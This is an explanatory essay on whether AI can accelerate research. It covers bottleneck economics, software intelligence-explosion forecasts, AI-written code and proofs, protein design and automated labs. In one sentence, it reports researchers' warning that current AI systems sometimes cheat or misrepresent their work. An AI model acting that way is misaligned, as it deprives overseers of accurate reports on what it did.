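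Automating a task does not always make it faster. A robot could give the injections in an asthma trial and record the attacks, but researchers would still have to wait a year for the result. In Jones's model, a task stops being a bottleneck when machines become very productive at it. Machines cannot become more productive at waiting, so counting the jobs that robots could do in a clinic would overstate how much time they could save.

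### Is θ really close to −1?

Jones's main evidence comes from a study of teams that he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They fitted a formula like the one above to hundreds of fields of science and invention to see how the impact of joint work varied with who took part. θ was below zero across the fields and about −1 in the median field. At that value, a researcher whose own work scores 1 and a colleague whose work scores 4 would together produce work that scores about 1.6, closer to the weaker partner's level.

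Ahmadpoor and Jones's finding is good evidence that the parts of a research project depend on one another. It is weaker evidence about AI, because they compared people with other people. A careless co-author may spoil a paper in ways unrelated to how much a shortage of laboratory time limits a brilliant theorist. Jones acknowledges this difference but thinks the same reasoning applies to machines.

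His other argument is that science has already had tools of almost infinite power. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, but his computer does it in about a minute. Economists do this kind of analysis all the time, yet their understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast as their computers. Jones makes the same point about telescopes and microscopes in his 2026 talk *AI in Research & Development*: astronomers still struggle to explain dark matter, and biologists still face many diseases they cannot treat. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), by Charles Jones, gives the likely reason, which is that people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

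The example is persuasive only if calculation was a large part of economics to begin with. If it was 5% of the work, making calculation a billion times faster would not quite triple the rate of progress, even with θ at zero, where no ceiling exists. If it was 30%, the same improvement should have made progress about 500 times as fast, and economists would surely have noticed. Nobody has a good measure of progress in economics, as Jones admits, and the questions may have become harder while the computers improved.

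The effect of mistakes is another clue to the value of θ. A student who gets 98% of exam answers right does very well, because the mark is an arithmetic mean, but a rocket with 98% of its parts working may not fly. Where failure at one critical task ruins the project, θ must be zero or lower. Much of drug development seems to be like this, since a compound that binds its target perfectly is useless if it damages the liver.

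A direct measurement would be better than any of these arguments. Jones suggests taking a research goal already broken down into tasks, varying how much help researchers get with each one, and observing how the result changes. PaperBench, a test of whether AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers, already splits the work into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. Similar experiments in biology would be slower and more expensive. Estimates from existing data can depend heavily on the version of the formula used. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) applied the same type of formula to computing power in AI research and got opposite answers from two versions of it.

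### What the model leaves out

Jones's model describes a single laboratory or company that pays the market price for everything. He defends this assumption by arguing that research is only about 3% of the economy. But if every drug company put its savings into trials at once, trial sites and eligible patients would become scarcer and more expensive, so the extra money would buy less.

The results, including the ceiling of 225 on research speed, also describe only the first moments after AI improves. They hold *Z* fixed, so they leave out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Jones expects that tendency to make the long-run effect on economic growth smaller than the initial jump.

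Other omissions may make the model too pessimistic. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note, makes the best case for this. It is about computing power in AI research, but several of its objections apply to any use of the formula.

One objection is that economists typically estimate θ from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varies only about twofold, then apply it to changes of a millionfold. It is hard to tell from such a narrow range whether output has a ceiling. If thinking and equipment have equal weight, doubling thinking alone raises output 1.41-fold when θ is 0 and 1.40-fold when θ is −0.2, a difference that no real study would detect. Increasing thinking a millionfold raises output 1,000-fold in the first case and 24-fold in the second. This objection should reduce confidence in the whole approach,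 including forecasts that assume θ is zero.

Forethought also objects that such estimates measure the effect of more workers, while AI might supply smarter ones. This is a fair objection to studies of factories, but a weaker one to Ahmadpoor and Jones's study, which compared researchers by the quality of their work, though only at human levels of intelligence.

The most important reply is that people reorganise their methods around whatever becomes abundant. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce has too few machines at first, but its managers eventually find a way of working that needs fewer machines per worker. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this could explain why θ looks clearly negative in the short run and close to zero over decades. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* also supports the idea, since in its model the way people organise work determines the formula's parameters.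 If so, θ depends partly on present methods and would change with better ones.

Researchers can often find ways around slow steps. If thinking became abundant, they might learn more from old data, replace one large experiment with several small ones, or choose a question that needs no new measurements. They would need only one good route to a result, so they could pick the one that relied least on slow steps. Forethought suggests that fast AI systems could reorganise AI research within days or weeks. Medical research could hardly change that quickly, because researchers would first have to validate each new method against the slow tests it was meant to replace.

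The share of human tasks may not stay fixed either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in which each 1% improvement in technology also shrinks the human-only share of tasks by some percentage. With θ at −1 in Jones's formula, halving the share that people must do quadruples the ceiling. If the share keeps shrinking, the ceiling keeps rising, and the speed of research depends on how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks.

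### Can more thinking make up for slow experiments?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold allowance for experiments depends on their use of a weighted geometric mean. This is equivalent to setting Jones's θ to zero, which means that slow experiments put no ceiling on how much added intelligence can speed up research.

The next table keeps their weight of 0.7 on thinking and changes only θ. It assumes, as in their conservative case, that laboratories and equipment stay as they are while thinking grows ten-million-fold. By their simpler calculation, making a century of progress in a decade would require a 600- to 1,000-fold rise in research effort.

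| θ | Rise in research effort | Ceiling, however much thinking is available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000-fold | None |
| −0.1 | 3,700-fold | 170,000-fold |
| −0.2 | 260-fold | 410-fold |
| −0.5 | 11-fold | 11-fold |
| −1 | 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold |

Their conclusion holds if θ is −0.1 but fails if it is −0.2. At −0.2 and below, even infinite thinking would not produce a century of progress in a decade. The calculation cannot show that such progress is likely, because θ is so hard to measure, or that it is impossible, because equipment would change too.

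MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect companies to build more laboratories, and this matters more than the extra thinking. With θ at −0.2, ten times as much equipment would raise research effort from 260-fold to about 2,100-fold, which is enough. With θ at −1, equipment would have to grow 180-fold, or 68% a year for ten years. Their other suggestions, robots that run experiments and simulations that replace them, would also help because they automate or avoid the slow tasks. When θ is below zero, only changes like these can raise the limit on research effort. AI may make the robots and simulations possible, but the forecast then depends on how soon they work and how many experiments they can take over, neither of which can be predicted well from the amount of thinking.

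Jones also disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse's view that overall progress is a simple average over fields. He thinks bottlenecks are probably nested, with slow tasks holding back each field and slow fields holding back the economy. Suppose half of all fields speed up 225-fold and the other half 1.44-fold. The simple average is a 113-fold speed-up, but the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the slow fields, is only 2.9-fold.

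Economists have not shown that θ is as low as −1 between fields, so the second figure is only an illustration. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two camps' growth forecasts to how seriously each takes such constraints. For human health, at least, Jones's view seems closer to the truth. People depend on many organs, and a patient cured of cancer can still die of heart disease.

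## Is AI speeding up its own research, and does that loop need experiments too?

Slow steps should hold back AI research less than almost any other science, because its experiments run on computers, many finish within hours, and none needs patients. By late 2026 AI was clearly speeding up this research, but the size of the effect is harder to establish because most of the figures come from companies that sell AI.

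### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have got round to before, such as fixing old bugs.

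Employees' estimates are lower. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, a new Claude model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

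Anthropic also gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they don't suggest that a real training run would become 52 times faster. The differences between the models, and between Claude and the human, are more informative.

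In a more ambitious trial, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

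The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those in Anthropic's products. Drug developers often face a similar problem, when compounds that work in a dish fail in patients. AI research also needs validation, because a method that works on small models may not work on large ones, and researchers have to train a large one to find out.

Both of these tests came with a score that Claude could try to raise. Much research has no such score, and the evidence there is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments from real working sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude everything up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the company's best model of November 2025. But the selection favored Claude,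 and in 127 other cases where the human's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can finish in hours or days. They also warn that current systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. Even so, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

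Chan and colleagues also quote OpenAI as saying that AI assists in practically all parts of the company, and Google as saying that it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code. How widely a company uses AI does not show how much faster its research goes.

METR, which is outside the AI companies, measures the longest software tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take 12 hours. According to Anthropic, this length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. AI systems are therefore improving faster, but the trend does not show how much of the improvement came from AI's help with the research, because companies were also using far more computing power.

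By Amdahl's law, AI research as a whole should speed up by less than the fourfold gain in output that employees reported. Anthropic's staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so human review has become a bottleneck. They also have many more ideas than the company can pursue. And a large training run can take three months or more, however quickly someone wrote the code for it.

### From a speed-up to an explosion

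In a software intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating because AI keeps improving AI software, with no added computing hardware. If AI instead doubled the speed of AI research only once, progress would continue at double speed.

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research, and its computers can run a million of these AI researchers. They make the software more efficient until the same computers can run two million. The next doubling is harder because the easiest ideas are gone. If each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last, the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time as before. If it takes less than twice the work, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and progress speeds up. If it takes more, each doubling takes longer, and progress slows down.

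Economists express this as *r*, the number of times software performance doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress holds steady when *r* is 1 and accelerates when it is higher. Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past improvement in software with the growth of the research effort behind it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes this comparison and finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

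Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI, with central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three uncertainty ranges extend below 1, one as far as 0.38. Using the average of the central values, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the second would take 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as now.

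That timetable depends on an odd implication of the estimates, that doubling the number of researchers at work makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure for "stepping on toes" would make it only 1.7 times as fast. With their figure and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration takes about 30 months instead of 17.

The estimates of *r* may also be too high. They come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and bigger computers may have made possible some of the gains attributed to researchers. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including those would raise *r*.

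This assumes that AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a different threshold for the partial automation of 2026. They measure AI systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself without more people or computers, each one-point rise on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising. AI can therefore speed up research a good deal before it reaches the threshold.

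### Three years of progress in one?

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) begins its forecast on the day an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each of which thinks 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour grows 900-fold, but software progress speeds up much less. In their simplest calculation, 30 times as many researchers make progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate work and share a fixed number of computers. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. After considering other methods, including surveys of AI researchers, they settle on a median speed-up of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32.

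Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1, and their median estimate is 1.2. They began with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision. They raised it to 4 to allow for gains in capability and for improvements after the main training, then cut it to 1.2 because computing power would stop growing and ideas would get harder to find. These adjustments are so large that a modest change in any one of them could push *r* below 1.

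Davidson and Houlden conclude that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, and about a 20% chance of compressing at least ten. They measure a year of progress by the recent pace, and assume that half of recent progress came from more computing power, so software would have to supply that half as well. The odds apply only once AI can do all the research, and only if nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe. They also tell readers not to trust the exact numbers.

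There must also be a limit to how much software can improve, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Davidson and Houlden guess that training could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching that limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that accelerating growth in finite systems usually flattens into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

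### The shortage of computing power

An AI researcher has to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works, and that takes chips. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed by definition, so millions of AI researchers would have to share it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments, which is equivalent to setting the bottleneck parameter θ to zero.

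The kind of formula that Jones uses for research in general shows what happens if θ is lower. With equal weight on computing power and thinking, it becomes

speed of progress = (½ × *C*^θ + ½ × *L*^θ)^(1/θ)

*C* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is the amount of thinking, and both are 1 today. When θ is below zero, *L*^θ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. Since *C* stays at 1, the sum inside the brackets falls towards ½, and the speed can never exceed (½)^(1/θ). At θ = −0.4 this limit is 2^2.5, or about 6 times today's speed. At θ = −0.2 it is 2^5, or 32 times.

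| θ | Speed with 1,000 times as much thinking | Ceiling, with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 times | None |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

Sceptics at Epoch AI argued that a software intelligence explosion would soon fizzle out, citing a value of about −0.4 from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. In a reply published by Forethought, Davidson doubts that factory data can settle the matter. He also argues that AI research depends on the number of experiments, not the number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

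Greater efficiency helps only if small experiments are good enough. As the best models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything about them, in which case greater efficiency would not help. Whitfill and Wu's two versions of the formula gave opposite answers because they differed on this point. Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale.

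Davidson answers that over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers can now run fewer experiments near that size. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and it has not.

But Epoch AI offers another explanation for that record in a newsletter post on software progress. Some inventions save more computing power the larger the model is. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computing power. Extrapolated to a recent large training run, the advantage from this and a few later changes exceeds 20,000-fold. Much of what looks like steady progress from new ideas may therefore come from two or three old ones whose benefits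 grew as companies bought more chips. If so, software progress would slow once the number of chips stopped growing. This is a long extrapolation from small experiments, covering a 100,000-fold increase in computing power, and it may not apply to gains from better training data.

Davidson also finds the ceilings in the table implausibly low. With θ at −0.4, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make software progress less than six times as fast. He thinks they could do much better by running smaller experiments, stopping hopeless ones early and making every part of the process more efficient. His argument rests on intuition, informed by conversations with AI researchers, but a little survey evidence supports it. Researchers guessed that with a tenth of their computing power, they would make progress about 40% more slowly. With equal weights and θ at zero, the formula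 predicts a 68% slowdown. An AI company could test the guess by giving one of its teams a tenth of the usual chips for a few months.

Davidson's best guess is that θ lies between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of computing power would probably not stop an explosion early on but might well stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training power within a year. Epoch AI's post leans toward the opposite view, but its author gives about a 15% chance of the same amount of software progress, so the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

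AI could also increase computing power by designing better chips and helping to manufacture more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for greater chip production. But both chip loops depend on factories, and Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

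### Can AI make its own training data?

AI systems need training examples as well as chips. In mathematics and programming they can produce their own by attempting problems, keeping the answers that pass a check, and training on those. How far this extends is in dispute.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that too much of the skill AI research requires has never been written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, he expects that AI would need months of recordings and would fail in its first attempt to learn from them. Such delays could stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI developers, says there are too few experts to design them, though he has a commercial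 interest in that claim.

Davidson replies that sceptics confuse a trained model with the method that trained it. A program trained on chess plays Go badly, but the learning method behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero produced expert players of both games. In a longer essay for Forethought, he argues that automated researchers would look for a method that learns from as few examples as a person does. With such a method, a modest amount of real-world data would be enough. If 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from.

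Davidson does expect some delay. AI systems learned today's techniques from millions of posts, tutorials and programs written by people, and no such material will exist for the techniques that AI invents. AI also can't improve by copying the best human experts once it surpasses them. He would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

His argument is reasonable for AI research, because AI companies can closely study the work they want to automate. Medicine is harder. Recordings of 1,000 pharmacologists would help an AI system learn their job, but would not reveal what an untested compound does to the liver, because no pharmacologist knows. Learning in the real world can also be slow. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars have taken decades because every round of learning has to be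 safe on real roads.

### Would a successful loop be enough?

Even a complete success would produce only better and cheaper thinking. Some economists have asked whether that alone could make the whole economy grow explosively. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, derive a condition for growth that keeps accelerating:

0.5 × *f*(research) + *f*(production) + *f*(software) + 5 × *f*(hardware) > 1

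Each *f* is the share of tasks that AI performs in one part of the economy. "Software" and "hardware" mean research on those technologies, "research" means all other research, and "production" means making goods and services. The multipliers are high where extra research has brought large gains and ideas have been slow to run out, and computer chips have by far the best record.

If AI did all software research and nothing else, the total would be exactly 1, so the question in the title has no clear answer. The software multiplier is a rounded figure. Data from Stockfish, a chess program, give 0.825, which is too low, while data from other software give about 1.3, which is enough. With the rounded figures, automating 5% of everything else as well would raise the total to about 1.3, and most of the increase would come from hardware. Davidson and colleagues assumed these shares in their 2026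 simulation of explosive growth.

The condition ignores the possibility that a shortage of one input could stop growth even if the others keep rising, which is the most important omission for drugs and materials. It rules this out by setting θ to zero throughout. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that they do not model bottlenecks or the time it takes to build things. They also ask why mechanised farming did not set off an explosion, given that tractors meant more food, which meant more people, who could design better tractors. Their answers include diminishing returns and limits that the model leaves out.

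Waiting for a trial to finish is one such limit. Suppose a company begins a 52-week trial of an asthma antibody on the day a software intelligence explosion starts, and the explosion fits three years of AI progress into that year. When the trial ends, the company will have much better software for analysing the results and designing its next antibody, but it will still have waited the full year to learn whether the current one prevents asthma attacks.

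## Why has AI sped up mathematics sooner than laboratory science?

AI has changed mathematics much faster than biology or materials science, probably mainly because mathematical results are quicker to check. A computer can check a proof in minutes or hours, once someone has written it in a language the computer can read. An asthma trial takes a year to check one prediction.

### Six months in mathematics

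djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the top 100 had recently fallen. By early December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

The ranking measures fame, which may overstate AI's contribution, because a company that wants to show off a model will aim it at famous problems. But mathematicians also wanted to solve these problems and had tried for decades. djbinder also checked whether AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

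The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from those at the negative even integers, have a real part of exactly 1/2. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a 199-page proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians could rule out zeros with real parts below 1 only in a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis. The October result implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10^24 is off by at most roughly 10^21. The November result reduces that limit to roughly 10^12.

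### What it costs to check a proof

The October proof was one of hundreds. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. It fully solved 63% of those 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

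Failing nine times in ten is acceptable only if the failures are easy to spot. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Every definition and step of a Lean proof is code, and a small core program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check requires no understanding of the idea behind the proof, and it is as reliable at the end of a long proof as at the start.

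Lean cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians meant, so a person has to read the statement, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. The statement for the zeta function result is nine lines long. People still have to check proofs that have no Lean version. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

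Some solutions can be checked without Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a collection of open problems chosen so that a short program can test any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows and columns filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody had found one when Epoch AI picked the problem, and the number of possible grids has more than 134,000 digits. But a laptop can check a grid in about a second by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

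Checking a proof by computer used to take years of work too. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After several years, the referees were only 99% sure it was right, and Hales and a team of colleagues then spent about 11 years translating it into a form that a computer could verify. AI now does much of that translation. OpenAI's model did it for ten earlier results, and thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computing. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, reported that this ability is changing the field. Checking a proof mostly takes careful thinking, so the same AI that found more proofs also made them easier to check.

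Understanding the proofs takes longer than producing them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton expects working through and digesting them all to take months. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he predicts that some uses would follow if mathematicians absorbed the new ideas. So far, AI has sped up the production of correct proofs much more than it has sped up understanding or using them.

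### What it costs to check a biological idea

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast. In mathematics and the search for better programs, a computer can check candidates at negligible cost, often as soon as an AI system generates them. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only partial information.

The effect of errors in laboratory tests is easy to underrate. Suppose one compound in 100 would work against a disease, and a test in cells catches 80% of the good compounds but also passes 10% of the useless ones. Of 1,000 compounds, the test passes eight good ones and 99 useless ones, so only about 7% of those that pass will work. A second test of the same quality raises the share to 39%, and a third to 84%, if the tests' mistakes are unrelated. In practice the mistakes are often related. For example, three tests on mouse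 tissue may all miss a danger that exists only in people. A Lean check of a proof has no such error rate, so it doesn't need to be repeated.

### One round in the laboratory

Biologists usually work in cycles of designing something, building it, testing it and learning from the result. The table gives typical times for an engineered protein, although these vary a good deal between laboratories.

| Stage | Usual time | What software and robots can shorten | What sets the remaining pace |
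|---|---|---|---|
| Design a protein | Hours to days | Nearly all of it | Computing |
| Build: order the DNA that encodes it | 3–10 days | Shipping and queues; a machine on site can deliver short pieces overnight | Chemical reactions that add one DNA letter at a time |
| Build: make the protein in bacteria and purify it | 3–5 days | Handling; mixtures without living cells skip some of the growing | Bacteria that divide every 20 to 30 minutes and need a night to multiply |
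| Test: does it bind its target? | Hours | Handling; hundreds of samples at once | The time molecules take to attach and let go |
| Test: what does it do to human cells? | 1–2 weeks | Feeding, imaging and counting | Cells that divide about once a day |
| Test: does it shrink a tumour in mice? | 2–3 months | Scheduling, measurement and analysis | Tumour growth and weeks of dosing |
| Learn from the result | Hours to days | Nearly all of it | Computing |

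A round of protein experiments might take 12 days: one for design, five for getting the DNA, four for making the protein, one for a binding test and one for analysis. If AI made the design and analysis instant, the round would still take ten days. A laboratory that also made its own DNA, worked without bacteria and used robots might cut the round to about three days, a quarter of the original time.

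If each round also includes a ten-week mouse study, the original round takes 82 days and the improved one takes 73, which is only 12% faster. The robots work as well as before, but most of the round is now spent waiting for tumours to grow.

### Two automated searches, and a disputed one

OpenAI's protein designs of November 2026 show how far AI has come with the first stage. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that general-purpose language models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, which usually requires specialised biology software. The model was given the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to stick to them. For one target, an immune receptor called IL-7Rα, it first proposed how the two proteins might touch, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow that contact. Specialised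 models supplied the amino-acid sequences for these shapes and selected the candidates to test.

Onava, a protein company, made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The comparison is loose because the two experiments shared only some of their targets, and success depends heavily on the target. The Japanese news site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successful designs bound one protein, IL-17A, and only one bound TrkA.

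If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, the success rates were 28% for IL-17A and 1.6% for TrkA. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory would need to test about ten designs for IL-17A and 190 for TrkA. Robots can test 190 designs nearly as quickly as ten, so a low success rate at this stage adds more expense than delay. It would add much more expense at a later stage, because testing 190 candidates in mice, with ten animals each, would take 1,900 mice.

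The success rate is close to the 9% that OpenAI's model achieved on open problems in mathematics. But a proof is finished once it passes its check, while a protein that binds its target has passed one early test. As oaoage notes, researchers still have to find out whether the protein binds only its target, stays stable, does anything useful and is safe.

Improving a protein that already works is easier than inventing one. In a second experiment, OpenAI's models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions bound the target.

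In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment that automated the whole cycle. Ginkgo runs a laboratory that outside users can control through software. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, in which a liquid extracted from bacteria makes protein without living cells. The language model GPT-5 chose the recipes, a program rejected any the robots could not carry out, and the robots mixed the ingredients, kept them warm and measured how much protein appeared. GPT-5 then used the results to plan the next batch. Over six rounds it tried about 36,000 recipes, and the best made protein 40% more cheaply than the best published method.

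The experiment's results were unusually easy to check because the protein was fluorescent, so a detector could measure the yield from its green light. The recipes might do less well with other proteins, and people still prepared reagents and looked after the machines. Once GPT-5 had access to relevant papers, it beat the published record in three rounds over about two months. The rounds averaged nearly three weeks, although the reactions finish within a day or so, which suggests that better logistics could have made the search a good deal faster without changing the chemistry.

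Automated checking has also gone wrong. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues described in *Nature* the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. To make compounds that computer models had predicted would be stable, robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and took X-ray measurements. Software interpreted the measurements and adjusted the recipes that had failed. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days of continuous work.

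Chemists led by Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had not made any new material. They found that its software had often fitted the X-ray patterns badly. They also found that the predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas similar elements in real powders often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known disordered compounds. Ceder accepted that a person could have analysed the samples better, but maintained that the A-Lab had shown a robot could make compounds to order.

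The robots made powders quickly, but human experts took several months to settle a dispute over what the powders were. If a program that checked mathematics had been as unreliable as the A-Lab's software, OpenAI's 372 results would have been far harder to verify.

### When can a simulation replace an experiment?

An accurate simulation would give laboratory scientists something like Lean, a check that needs only computing. This already works in parts of physics where the underlying laws are known and the calculations are feasible. For example, supercomputers can solve Einstein's equations for colliding black holes well enough to predict the gravitational waves that a collision sends out. Astronomers use these predictions to recognise real signals.

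In biology the calculation is often out of reach even though the physics is known. A molecular dynamics program calculates the forces between the atoms in a protein, moves each atom slightly and repeats. Each step covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one second takes 500 trillion steps. One graphics chip can reasonably simulate 200 billionths of a second per day for a medium-sized protein, and at that speed one second would take more than 13,000 years. Many of the events that matter to a drug designer, such as a drug detaching from its target, take seconds or longer. Faster computers and better shortcuts help, but a whole cell contains billions of proteins, and nobody has measured most of the numbers such a simulation would need.

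Good data can make up for a calculation that would take too much computing. AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures instead of simulating how proteins fold, and in a blind test in 2020 its predictions were typically off by about the width of an atom. The organisers used structures that laboratories had just measured but not yet released, so the answers could not have been in AlphaFold's training data.

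AlphaFold turned a measurement that could take months or years into a calculation that takes minutes, and biologists now skip the measurement in many projects. Optimists can cite that speed-up, while sceptics can cite the half-century of measurements behind it, which cost over $10 billion at a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure. Both are right, but the sceptics' point matters more for the next problem. Researchers recorded protein structures in a standard format and shared them in a public archive. No comparable archive covers what compounds do to a human liver, and companies often keep their failures private. Building one would require doing the experiments, though governments or companies with automated laboratories could perhaps finish in far less than 50 years.

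The protein shapes that AlphaFold predicts are valuable clues to what a drug might do, but they do not show whether blocking a protein will help a patient. In protein design, too, good scores on computer tests do not guarantee useful proteins. OpenAI wrote of an earlier model, GPT-4b micro, that such tests are often of limited value because nobody knows whether better scores mean more useful proteins.

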